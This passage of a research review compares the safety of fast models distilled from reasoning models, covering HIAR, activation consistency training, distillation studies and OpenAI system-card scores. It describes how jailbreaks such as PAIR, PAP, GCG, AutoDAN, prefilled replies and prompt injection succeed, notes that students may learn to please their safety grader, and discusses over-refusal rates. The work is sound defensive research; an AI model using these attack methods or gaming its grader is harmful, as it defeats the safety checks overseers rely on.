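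*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) improved direct answers to reasoning questions by rotating one hidden state, but the useful direction differed for each question. This is a reason to doubt that the reasoning can be built into the weights, because one update shared by all requests can keep only what their reasoning has in common.

### How HIAR trains a model

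The training data begins with a harmful request and a harmful answer. A teacher model then writes reasoning in four parts: an analysis of the harm, a strategy for avoiding it, a revision of the answer and a final check. In one example, the user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. The reasoning starts by favouring night. It then turns to whether that answer is harmful, which it had not yet considered, identifies it as practical advice for a crime, and ends in a refusal.

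Sometimes the teacher's reasoning leads to a harmful answer. The team kept these cases and asked the teacher to find the flaw and write a corrected version. A model trained this way had an attack success rate of 5.8%, compared with 14.6% for one trained only on chains that were safe from the start. Corrected mistakes may therefore also be useful for other kinds of distillation.

HIAR then spreads the four phases over the depth of the model, much as Deng and colleagues spread reasoning along a diagonal. Each phase p has an anchor layer Dₚ and a target hidden state Tₚ. A layer k between two anchors gets a mixture of their targets:

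target for layer k = (1 − a) · Tₚ₋₁ + a · Tₚ, where a = (k − Dₚ₋₁) / (Dₚ − Dₚ₋₁)

If the anchors are eight layers apart, with phase one at layer 8 and phase two at layer 16, training moves layer 12 towards the average of the two phases' states. Early layers so learn to analyse the harm, and later layers learn to decide on the response.

The fine-tuned version of HIAR minimises two errors together, one in the final answer and one in the hidden states:

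λ₁ · cross-entropy on the answer + (λ₂/N) · Σ ‖hₖ − target for layer k‖², summed over the N layers

To protect the model's other abilities, each training step also calculates g_general, the direction that would most affect its performance on general tasks. It then removes that direction from the safety update g_safe:

g = g_safe − (g_safe · g_general / ‖g_general‖²) · g_general

The closed-form version skips this training and calculates ΔW directly from the formula in the previous section, with harmless examples included. This takes seconds, while fine-tuning takes hours. Starting the fine-tuning from the calculated weights made it about four times faster.

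### HIAR's results

The team tested HIAR on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with the automated jailbreaks PAIR, PAP, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG attaches a string of characters optimised to weaken refusals, while AutoDAN generates readable jailbreak prompts. STAIR, the strongest competing method, has the model reason about safety in text before it answers. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Method | Llama, GCG | Llama, PAP | Llama, AutoDAN | Llama, PAIR | Llama average | Qwen average |
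|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.2 | 92.4 | 29.7 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| Training on human feedback | 22.2 | 84.4 | 33.1 | 39.1 | 44.7 | 42.2 |
| STAIR | 5.4 | 29.5 | 18.2 | 11.3 | 16.1 | 14.5 |
| HIAR, closed-form | 6.2 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| HIAR, fine-tuned | 5.8 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

A model that writes no safety reasoning resisted these attacks about twice as well as one that does. The difference was largest on PAP, which uses persuasive false pretexts. Writing out its reasoning may make a model more likely to accept a pretext, because it can produce arguments for doing so.

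HIAR used over 34% less compute at inference than methods trained on written reasoning, and about the same amount as the base model. General ability barely changed. Llama's score on school mathematics went from 85.6% to 85.3%. On DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 87.5% to 8.7%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 87.8% to 86.6%.

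The over-refusal rate rose from 1.2% to 1.4% with fine-tuning and to 2.1% with the closed-form version. On the same test, Claude Opus refused 18.8% of requests. But the team measured the increase only on Llama 2, not on the two models in the table, and didn't name the set of harmless requests. It's therefore unclear whether the set included requests that sound alarming, which is where a tendency to refuse would show.

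### Judgment, or a tendency to refuse?

HIAR's results show that a model can become much harder to jailbreak without writing any reasoning, but not that it has internalised the reasoning. The chains of thought in the training data lead from a harmful request to a harmless response. In the convenience-store example that response is a refusal, though the teacher's instructions to keep the original intent and remove the harmful content also allow partial answers. Attack success rates can't show whether the model learned to give safe partial answers, because these score the same as refusals. A low-rank update trained on this data could simply strengthen the model's tendency to refuse whatever it already partly recognises as harmful. The experiments didn't test this inference directly, but several of the results support it.

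The quality of the teacher made little difference. The PAIR attack succeeded against Llama 7.3% of the time when OpenAI's o3 had written the reasoning and 10.4% when Llama-2-7B had, compared with 51.3% with no defence. If the update transferred the teacher's judgment, a far better teacher should have made more of a difference.

HIAR also did badly against unfamiliar attacks. The team kept two kinds of jailbreak out of the training data. One, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns, succeeded over 80% of the time. The other, ArtPrompt, which hides a forbidden word in a picture made of text characters, succeeded about 75% of the time. After the team calculated a patch from a request that had succeeded, the rates fell to 12.5% and 15.2%. Fast repairs like this are useful, but a model that had learned to reason about harm should have needed them less.

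Such an update might bring out a model's existing ability to refuse without adding any judgment. *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* (Wang, 2025) argues that training a model to reason masks its safety mechanisms without erasing them. Its method, SafeReAct, restores safe behaviour with a small LoRA update trained only on harmful inputs.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the model learned more than a crude tendency to refuse. Corrected chains worked better than chains that were safe from the start, so the content of the reasoning did matter. The over-refusal rate also rose by no more than a fraction of a percentage point, and a crude tendency to refuse should have raised it further, but the test was thin, so this is limited evidence.

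A better experiment would train the same kind of update on bare refusals of the same requests, then compare the two models on dual-use questions and on harmless requests that sound alarming. It would also include a model trained on the same chains of thought that still writes them out, which HIAR's main comparison lacks. STAIR used a different method and data, so its higher attack success rate doesn't show that writing the reasoning out is worse than internalising it.

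There are other reasons for caution about the experiments. The main test and the experiment on corrected chains both used AdvBench, a standard set of openly harmful requests. Apart from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, nearly all the models had fewer than 13 billion parameters. One of the rival defences, a filter meant to block suspicious text, appears to raise AutoDAN's success rate against Llama from 29.7% to 87.5%. A filter shouldn't do that, so the comparisons with weaker methods may not be reliable.

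### Training the moment before the answer

Activation consistency training, or ACT, also sets targets for hidden states, but the targets don't come from reasoning. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, started from the fact that a model may refuse a harmful request when it is plain and comply when it is disguised. ACT trains the model to have the same hidden states in both cases. It minimises

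Σ ‖h_new(disguised request) − h_old(plain request)‖²

summed over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The comparison method trains on outputs, so that the model gives the disguised request the answer it would have given to the plain one.

The team tested both methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off, which makes this one of the few experiments on a large fast model. After ACT, jailbreaks still succeeded 38.1% of the time, and the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After training on outputs, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time, but the model answered only 75.5% of those harmless requests. Combining the methods gave almost the same result as training on outputs alone.

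The order was reversed on reasoning models. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied ACT to about six tokens per prompt, the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. For each model, they used about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests, plus 100 ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and let it make 40 attempts at each harmful request. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, and accuracy on MMLU.

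| Model | No defence | ACT | Training on outputs | MMLU before | MMLU after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 30 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 36 | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 | 57 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 15 | 75.9 | 70.1 |

This is impressive protection against a determined attacker, though it cost 3 to 8 points of general knowledge. Training on outputs cost less.

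Shah and colleagues also tested whether the refusals depended on the written reasoning. They took chains of thought that had led the original models to comply and put them in the thinking sections of the trained models. The models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on outputs complied. On Qwen3-8B, the team also added the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the model trained with ACT still refused all 82 requests. Models trained with ACT evidently decide to refuse before the reasoning begins, at the point where refusal probes can read the decision and where a fast model also has to make it.

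However, ACT's effect also looks simple, as HIAR's may be. The team averaged the changes ACT made to the hidden states to get one direction per layer. Adding this direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model led to compliance with most of them. At moderate strength, adding the direction caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them. The direction's effect therefore depends somewhat on the request, but one direction can hardly encode a policy.

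ACT has an advantage for safe completions because its target is whatever the model does with the plain request. If the model partly answers the plain version, ACT should teach it to partly answer the disguised version too. But ACT needs a plain version to match, and the question about how thieves get past banks' login codes has none because it isn't a disguise for anything.

### What one pass can't do

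A step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can complete in one pass. Even perfect training can't remove this limit, because training doesn't add layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason, concludes that writing tokens gives models extra passes, which let them run algorithms that they can't run in a single pass.

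A model may not need 100 layers to replace a chain of 100 steps, because it may find a shorter way to the same result. For example, a written solution to the parity problem, which asks whether a row of digits contains an odd number of ones, goes through the digits in order. A model could instead count all the ones at once and check whether the total is odd. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proved that transformers with several layers can learn parity when training gradually removes the written steps. If the removals grow in size, the number of training stages rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so 16 steps take about four stages.

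*Learning through Internalization* (2026) went further with simulated machines that change state each time they read a symbol. Transformers with four layers learned to give the final state after 15 to 25 symbols without writing down the states in between, and in some cases one layer was enough. The models seem to hold the intermediate results side by side across their width rather than in successive layers. The fixed number of layers does limit a model, but the number of steps in a chain of thought doesn't show whether a task exceeds that limit.

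Researchers disagree about how much of the reasoning in large models already happens this way. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a decisive part of the reasoning often happens in hidden states before it appears in the text, including some inferences that link two facts. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that models plan only a limited way ahead in their hidden states. On simple tasks, these states may contain a rough idea of the answer early on, but they don't contain a full plan for a long chain of reasoning.

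In safety decisions, the limit should matter least when a model can weigh everything at once. The locksmith story combines a dangerous topic, a request for working steps and a fictional frame, and a model can detect all three in parallel. The conversation about the sister's bank may also be manageable if the model only has to add up warning signs, such as personal details and a request for a script.

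The limit should matter most when each step depends on the result of the one before. In some ciphers, unlike ROT13, each decoded letter sets the key for the next, so the model would have to decode the message in order before it could judge it. The same is true of a conversation where a late message makes sense only after the model has worked out what an earlier one referred to. It is also true of a dual-use request that falls under an exception to a rule, if the exception depends on a fact the model has to infer first.

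*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse less often when they have to infer a harmful aim in steps, and that more reasoning helps. In long contexts, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely 12% of the time at low reasoning effort and 63% at high effort. Low effort still includes some written reasoning, so a model that writes none could do worse.

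## How far do students fall short in controlled experiments?

A fast student can be less safe than its reasoning teacher because training passed on the teacher's behaviour imperfectly, because the student answers without written reasoning, or both. Imagine a second copy of the student that learned from the same teacher but still writes out its reasoning. If each name stands for that model's error rate (attack success or over-refusal), then

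fast student − teacher = (reasoning student − teacher) + (fast student − reasoning student)

The brackets distinguish the loss caused by copying from the loss caused by removing the reasoning. Researchers have studied both, but on different models, and nobody seems to have measured them together.

### Seven teachers and six students

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied how far student models fall short of the teachers they copy. Six of the seven teachers were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The seventh was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The six students were ordinary chat models: four versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

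The training followed the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, except that each student learned from a teacher model's reasoning and answers instead of its own. The prompts came from STAR-41K, a collection labelled by type of harm, in which crime makes up 30% and hate and harassment 23%. The team discarded teacher responses that the moderation model Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. After fine-tuning, the team trained the students further with reinforcement learning.

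The safety tests used 1,405 prompts from DAN (a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online), 2,000 from WildJailbreak and 313 from StrongREJECT. Llama Guard 3 was again the judge, and it had also been the grader in reinforcement learning. The students may therefore have learned to get good ratings from it, including where those ratings are wrong.

The table shows the results of fine-tuning the largest student, Qwen 2.5 14B, with the six DeepSeek teachers. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates and the last two are accuracy on general tests, all in per cent.

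| Teacher | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 35.4 | 29.7 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 20.3 | 22.2 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 27.4 |
| 7B | 18.3 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 68.4 | 59.9 |
| 8B | 13.0 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| 14B | 13.6 | 15.4 | 11.8 | 84.3 | 59.8 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 21.0 | 17.2 | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| 70B | 14.8 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 84.1 | 64.2 |

Every teacher made this student safer, but the 8B teacher did best on all three sets, and the 32B teacher did little better than the 1.5B one on two of them. Sampling error on WildJailbreak is about ±2 percentage points, so the difference between 9.8% and 21.0% is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. On StrongREJECT it is about ±4 points, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance.

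The larger teachers were themselves safer on the training prompts. A safer teacher therefore doesn't reliably produce a safer student, which contradicts Shi and colleagues' earlier finding that the gap grows with the difference in size. *ThinkSafe* also found that larger teachers didn't consistently give a better balance of safety and reasoning ability. Filtering may explain this. Once the judge has removed a weak teacher's unsafe responses, the rest may be about as safe as a strong teacher's, and the result would then depend on how well the student can imitate them.

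Distillation from the wrong teacher can make a small student less safe than it was before training. Llama 3.2 1B initially complied with 18.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Distillation from the 8B teacher cut this to 11.0%, but distillation from the 14B teacher raised it to 44.1%, and from the 70B teacher to 47.3%.

Teacher size did matter for general ability. The 14B student lost 48% to 57% of its general ability when it learned from the 1.5B teacher. Its MMLU score was 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. A developer who measured only attack success would have considered this student a reasonable choice.

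The training also gave some protection against PAIR, an adaptive attack. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B trained with the 8B teacher, and from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B trained with the 70B teacher.

All these students write out their reasoning before they answer, so their losses don't come from removing it. A fast student would start with these losses. The study doesn't measure how much removing the reasoning would add to them, because it has no student trained on the same answers alone.

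### Where do the unsafe answers come from?

Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt from students of the 14B teacher. On many of the prompts that students had answered unsafely on a single try, they answered safely more than half the time. These students can evidently reach the right verdict, but not consistently.

To explain this, they compared each trained student with the chat model it had started as. Write q for the trained student, p₀ for the original and t₁, t₂ and so on for the L tokens of a prompt and response. The average divergence is

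(1/L) · Σ D_KL( q(· | t₁ … tₗ₋₁) ‖ p₀(· | t₁ … tₗ₋₁) ), summed over l

When a student gave an unsafe response, it predicted the text much as the original model would have. Its predictions differed more from the original model's when it gave a safe response.

This measure is noisy because most tokens have nothing to do with safety. Suppose two 200-token responses diverge from the original equally, except at five decisive tokens where the safe one diverges by 2 more. The averages differ by only 5 × 2 / 200 = 0.05. Hidden states gave a clearer separation. With h for the trained student's hidden state at the last token of the response and h₀ for the original's state at the same token and layer, their similarity is

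h · h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

The cosine similarity between the model's internal states before and after training equals 1 when the two states point in the same direction. It was higher for unsafe responses, so training had changed the model's internal state less for those responses than for safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the student retains the original model's unsafe behaviour despite the reasoning it has learned.

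Part of this has a simpler explanation. The training teaches students to refuse harmful requests, so a compliant answer will look more like the original model's output than a refusal will, whether or not the request was harmful. A test on harmless requests that sound alarming would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't report over-refusal.

### Choosing the best of eight

The system can also use the comparison with the original model to choose among responses. The student writes eight, and the system returns the one with the lowest similarity to the original. Averaged over all teacher-student pairs, this reduced attack success rates by a relative 28.2% on DAN, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. After reinforcement learning, the relative reductions on the same benchmarks were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%.

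Choosing the response in which the student was most confident works in mathematics, but here it raised attack success by 46%, 76% and 87% on the three sets. These students were evidently more confident when they complied than when they refused.

Safety improved, but general ability fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on MMLU. Choosing by average divergence lowered the same scores by 29.8% and 36.4%. The selection also gave almost no protection against PAIR, which still succeeded 66% of the time against Llama 3.2 1B and 18% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

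The method is too slow for a voice assistant because the system has to generate eight chains of thought and eight answers, then run the original model on each. Even if it does this in parallel, it can't start speaking until the answers are complete, because the measure uses the last token. The method also might not help a model that doesn't reason. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied it to ordinary chat models, using their raw pretrained versions as the originals, attack success changed by less than 3% on every set.

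A developer could instead do the sampling during training and fine-tune a fast student on the selected answers. Users would not have to wait for eight responses, but any bias towards refusal in the selection would pass to the student.

### One model with and without reasoning

A developer can also remove the reasoning from a single model and see what changes. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models, including ten that can run either with reasoning (slow mode) or without it (fast mode). To run GPT-OSS-120B in fast mode, they started its output at the marker for the final answer, skipping the reasoning that normally comes first. A moderation model judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted.

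In the strongest attack tested, the attacker writes the opening of the model's output. On AdvBench, GPT-OSS-120B stayed completely safe in slow mode, but the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time in fast mode. Without the attacker's opening, fast mode was almost perfectly safe on AdvBench and two other test sets. So this model needed written reasoning to recover from the attacker's opening, but not to handle plain harmful requests.

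The comparison slightly favors slow mode. In slow mode, the attacker's text comes at the start of the reasoning, so the model has time to reconsider before writing its own answer. In fast mode, the text is the start of the answer, where Qi and colleagues found safety training to be weakest. The attack also requires an interface that lets users write part of the model's reply, which they can't do on a phone call.

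Ordinary jailbreaks are closer to what a product would face. Reasoning made both GPT-OSS models, Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air safer against them, but it made openPangu-Embedded-7B and several Qwen3 models less safe. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for four models on SorryBench, which includes many jailbreaks.

| Model | Slow: unsafe reasoning | Slow: unsafe answer | Slow: either unsafe | Fast |
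|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8 | 13.3 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 6.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.6 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Average | 10.9 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 9.3 |

Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. By this measure, reasoning tripled Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate. But the judge sometimes flagged reasoning that just discussed a harmful request before refusing it, and many products show users only the answer. Judged on answers alone, the average unsafe rate was slightly higher with reasoning (10.8%) than without (9.3%), although Qwen3-32B still gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers when it reasoned.

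Other tests of Qwen3 disagree about how thinking affects safety. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gave the models 2,000 harmful requests and found that thinking increased harmful answers at every size, most of all in the largest model. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking increased risk in the smallest and largest models but reduced it in mid-sized ones. It also measured how severe a response was and how easily someone could act on it, which may explain some of the disagreement.

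The clearest pattern is that reasoning helped the GPT-OSS models, as it did when Ri and colleagues compared responses to harmful prompts with thinking on and off. If deliberative alignment is the reason, a developer stands to lose more by removing the reasoning of a good deliberative teacher than by removing Qwen3's. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in many other ways.

A two-mode model with its thinking turned off is an imperfect stand-in for a fast model. Li and colleagues also compared pairs of fast and reasoning models that developers had trained separately from the same base. In two Qwen pairs, the reasoning model was more vulnerable under normal conditions but less vulnerable when the attacker wrote the opening of its output. In the Ministral 3 14B pair, the fast model was safer throughout. These fast models are closer to actual products, but the two models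 in each pair differed in their training as well as in how much they reasoned.

### What if the teacher passes on only its reasoning ability?

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models to improve their reasoning, not their safety. Li and colleagues found that this generally made the models less safe in both fast and slow modes. In their most extreme example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the attacker appended encouraging text to harmful requests from AdvBench. The attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against the original Llama 3.1 chat model and 58.6% of the time against DeepSeek's student. Pathmanathan and Huang list Llama 3.3 as the student's starting model, so some of the difference may come from comparing two versions of Llama. However, distillation made two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, more resistant to this kind of attack.

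Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's students were much safer with thinking turned off. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, because a student can be safer with thinking off than on and still be less safe than the model it came from.

Distillation that doesn't target reasoning can also cause this damage. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same trade-off when the training data consists only of harmless instructions. The students became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the template that wrapped the training prompts strengthened the effect. A developer who distils a fast model for general quality therefore can't assume that its existing safety training will remain effective.

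Adding safety data doesn't guarantee success either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes fine-tuning students on responses from OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini to help them resist jailbreaks in several languages. The students became less safe, although jailbreaks had succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's chain of thought, so this was close to answer-only distillation. The paper suggests that the students may have magnified the teacher's few mistakes or forgotten some of their earlier safety training. No student also learned from the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the lack of it made the students less safe.

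Measuring only attack success can also miss changes in other behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary chat models on several kinds of behaviour. Distillation made the models better at protecting private data. After seeing three examples of how to protect it, the distilled models leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the chat models. But they often refused harmless prompts in a test of moral judgment.

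### The missing experiment

To measure the loss from removing the reasoning, a team would need a student and a teacher that reasons well about a safety policy. It would collect the teacher's responses to a fixed set of prompts and train two copies of the student, one on the reasoning and answers, the other on the same answers alone. It would then test both copies, the teacher and the untrained student on the same hard cases, including disguised requests, dual-use questions, long conversations and harmless requests that sound alarming. It would need to measure attack success, over-refusal and the quality of partial answers.

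Even then, the two copies would not train on the same amount of text. If a response contains 300 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer, the copy with reasoning trains on four times as much text. Training a third copy on four times as many answers would show whether any advantage came from the reasoning or just from the amount of data.

*ThinkSafe* came close by removing the reasoning from a student's refusals and scoring both kinds of error, but it kept the reasoning in the harmless examples. It also compared DirectRefusal, which trains models to refuse harmful requests immediately, with STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples in which a larger teacher reasons from a policy. Each cell shows the average harmful-response rate on three sets, then the over-refusal rate, in per cent.

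| Student | Immediate refusals | Reasoned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.7 / 61.6 | 30.6 / 10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 / 32.0 | 24.9 / 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1 / 37.6 | 18.3 / 6.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B student | 45.4 / 43.6 | 49.9 / 2.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B student | 21.9 / 50.0 | 14.1 / 12.0 |

For the two larger Qwen3 models, the two methods gave almost identical harmful-response rates, but training on immediate refusals led to about five times as much over-refusal. The methods differed in data as well as format, so the table can't show how much of the over-refusal came from the lack of reasoning.

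Moderation models allow cleaner comparisons because developers want them to be fast and can train them to give verdicts with or without reasoning. In *DynaGuard* (2025), the same model scored only 1.3% lower on F1, a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, when it gave its verdict without reasoning first. *DT-Guard* (2026) trained a model on reasoning but had it give verdicts directly. Training on full chains of thought made those verdicts worse, while including reasoning selectively and concentrating on hard cases made them better. This suggests that training on some reasoning can help a student that answers without it, but that adding more doesn't always help.

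Reasoning can still change a moderation model's verdict in individual cases. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that learns when to reason. By the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict for about 23% of policies, and less often made a right verdict wrong. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) distils a reasoning teacher into a model that compares "safe" and "unsafe" hypotheses in its hidden states, during a single pass over the prompt. But all these models only classify text, so they aren't a test of safe completions.

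Fu and colleagues used suitable hard cases and varied how much the same model reasoned, but never turned its reasoning off.

A team could run much of the missing experiment with Pathmanathan and Huang's materials. It could delete the reasoning from their training examples, retrain the same six students on the answers alone, and add harmless but alarming-sounding requests to the tests. The team would also need a better teacher, since DeepSeek's students have no documented safety training.

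## How do deployed fast models compare with reasoning models?

Without that experiment, the best evidence about deployed models comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish when they release a model. OpenAI has often tested its fast and reasoning models on the same prompts, but its cards don't say that it distilled the fast models from the reasoning ones. The GPT-5.2 card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), says that reasoning helps models follow OpenAI's policies, but doesn't describe how the fast models learned them.

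OpenAI sells its fast models under the name "Instant", but some of them can reason before responding. GPT-5.1 Instant can determine when to do so, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). GPT-5.5 Instant runs at a low reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

The scores therefore give only a lower bound on how safe a distilled fast model could be. If an Instant model matches a reasoning model, then a model can be that safe with little or no thinking, however OpenAI trained it. If it scores lower, better training might still make it as safe.

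Unless noted otherwise, the figures below are percentages of replies that don't break OpenAI's policy, so higher is better. OpenAI built most of the test sets from cases its models had handled badly, and failure rates in ordinary use are far lower.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's fast models caught up with its reasoning models on one jailbreak test between August and November 2025. The test, which OpenAI adapted from StrongREJECT, wraps a known jailbreak around a harmful request. The August version of GPT-5's fast model replied safely 68.3% of the time. OpenAI raised this to 85.0% with an update in October and to 97.6% with GPT-5.1 Instant in November. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored 97.4% and 96.7%.

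The October update halved the failures before OpenAI introduced adaptive thinking with GPT-5.1 Instant, so it is the more useful evidence about a model that never thinks. That improvement presumably came from better training. The later improvement could also have come from training, or from GPT-5.1 Instant thinking first when a request looked suspicious. The card doesn't report how often the model did this.

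The next fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 87.8% in December, compared with 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant and 97.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI attributes some of the errors to its grader and the rest to a regression on requests for help with illegal activities. Part of the drop from GPT-5.1 Instant may also reflect a harder test. OpenAI had removed the prompts that all its models handled safely, which should lower the score of any model that makes mistakes, yet the card lists the same score for GPT-5.1 Instant as before. OpenAI may have carried that figure over from the unfiltered set.

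OpenAI's Production Benchmarks cover a wider range of harms with difficult conversations from real use. The table shows the number of categories in which each kind of model scored higher.

| Fast model | Reasoning model | Fast model ahead | Equal | Reasoning model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 6 | 0 | 7 |
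| GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Many of these differences are small, and the two cards give no margins of error. But the lead changes too often to depend only on whether a model reasons, so each version's training must matter a good deal.

Reasoning models consistently scored higher on requests for help with illegal activities. Their lead was less than two percentage points with GPT-5.1, but with GPT-5.2 they scored 95.3% and the fast model scored 82.7%. Such requests can be dual-use, like the question about login codes.

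Training can quickly close a gap between fast and reasoning models, as results on prompt injection show. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads through a tool. On a test with simulated email, GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 57.5% of attacks and GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 81.1%. One release later, the fast model resisted 99.7% and the reasoning model 97.8%. But OpenAI took the test from the same data it used for training, and cautions that the scores don't measure resistance to new attacks.

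These scores don't measure how useful the safe replies were. On the hardest part of HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against a checklist written for each question, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 17.2% and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 42.0%. Longer answers tend to score higher on this test, so length may explain some of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that a fast model can stay within the policy and still give much weaker answers.

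### When the fast model was safer

The largest lead for a fast model was on the mental health test, which covers conversations with signs that the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. GPT-5's fast model scored 25.1% in August and 94.4% after the October update, while GPT-5 Thinking scored 46.6%.

OpenAI describes such tests as typically very long conversations in which earlier turns already contain bad replies from past models. They are hard because the model has to break with its own apparent behaviour to respond well. The reasoning model failed more than half the time and the updated fast model about one time in eighteen, even though written reasoning might be expected to help.

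This is probably because OpenAI had trained the October model, but not yet GPT-5 Thinking, for these conversations, since it introduced the test with an update on sensitive conversations. The reasoning models then improved to 68.4% with GPT-5.1 and 91.5% with GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 Instant still scored higher, at 99.5%. The row is good evidence that a model can handle a difficult subject without much reasoning once its training covers it, but weak evidence that reasoning does harm. The appropriate reply to someone with delusions may also vary little between conversations, which would make it easier to learn than the line between safe and unsafe detail in chemistry.

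Later updates to GPT-5.5 Instant had a similar effect in conversations about self-harm with a simulated user who responds to the model's messages. The share of safe replies rose from 83.9% for the original version to 85.2% after a May 2026 update and 96.7% after a June update, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

Differences on these tests may not carry over to ordinary use. GPT-5.1 Instant scored six points lower than the October model on the mental-health test, but it seemed slightly better when OpenAI compared the two on live traffic. That comparison had wide margins of error because bad replies are so rare in live traffic.

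### Biology and cybersecurity

GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, which required extra safeguards. Its system card compares it with two reasoning models in both fields. In biology, a reply counts as safe if it refuses to give information about making weapons, or if it is a safe completion that answers a dual-use request only in general terms that nobody could act on.

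| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, production data | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Biology, easy synthetic cases | 97.6 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Biology, hard synthetic cases | 89.4 | 81.3 | 48.1 |
| Cybersecurity, production data | 96.4 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic cases | 97.3 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

The fast model was almost as safe as GPT-5.5 Thinking on biology requests from real use, but it failed more than half of the hard synthetic cases, nearly three times as often as the reasoning model. This is the clearest sign in any of these cards that a fast model can seem as safe as a reasoning model on ordinary requests and still be much less safe on difficult ones.

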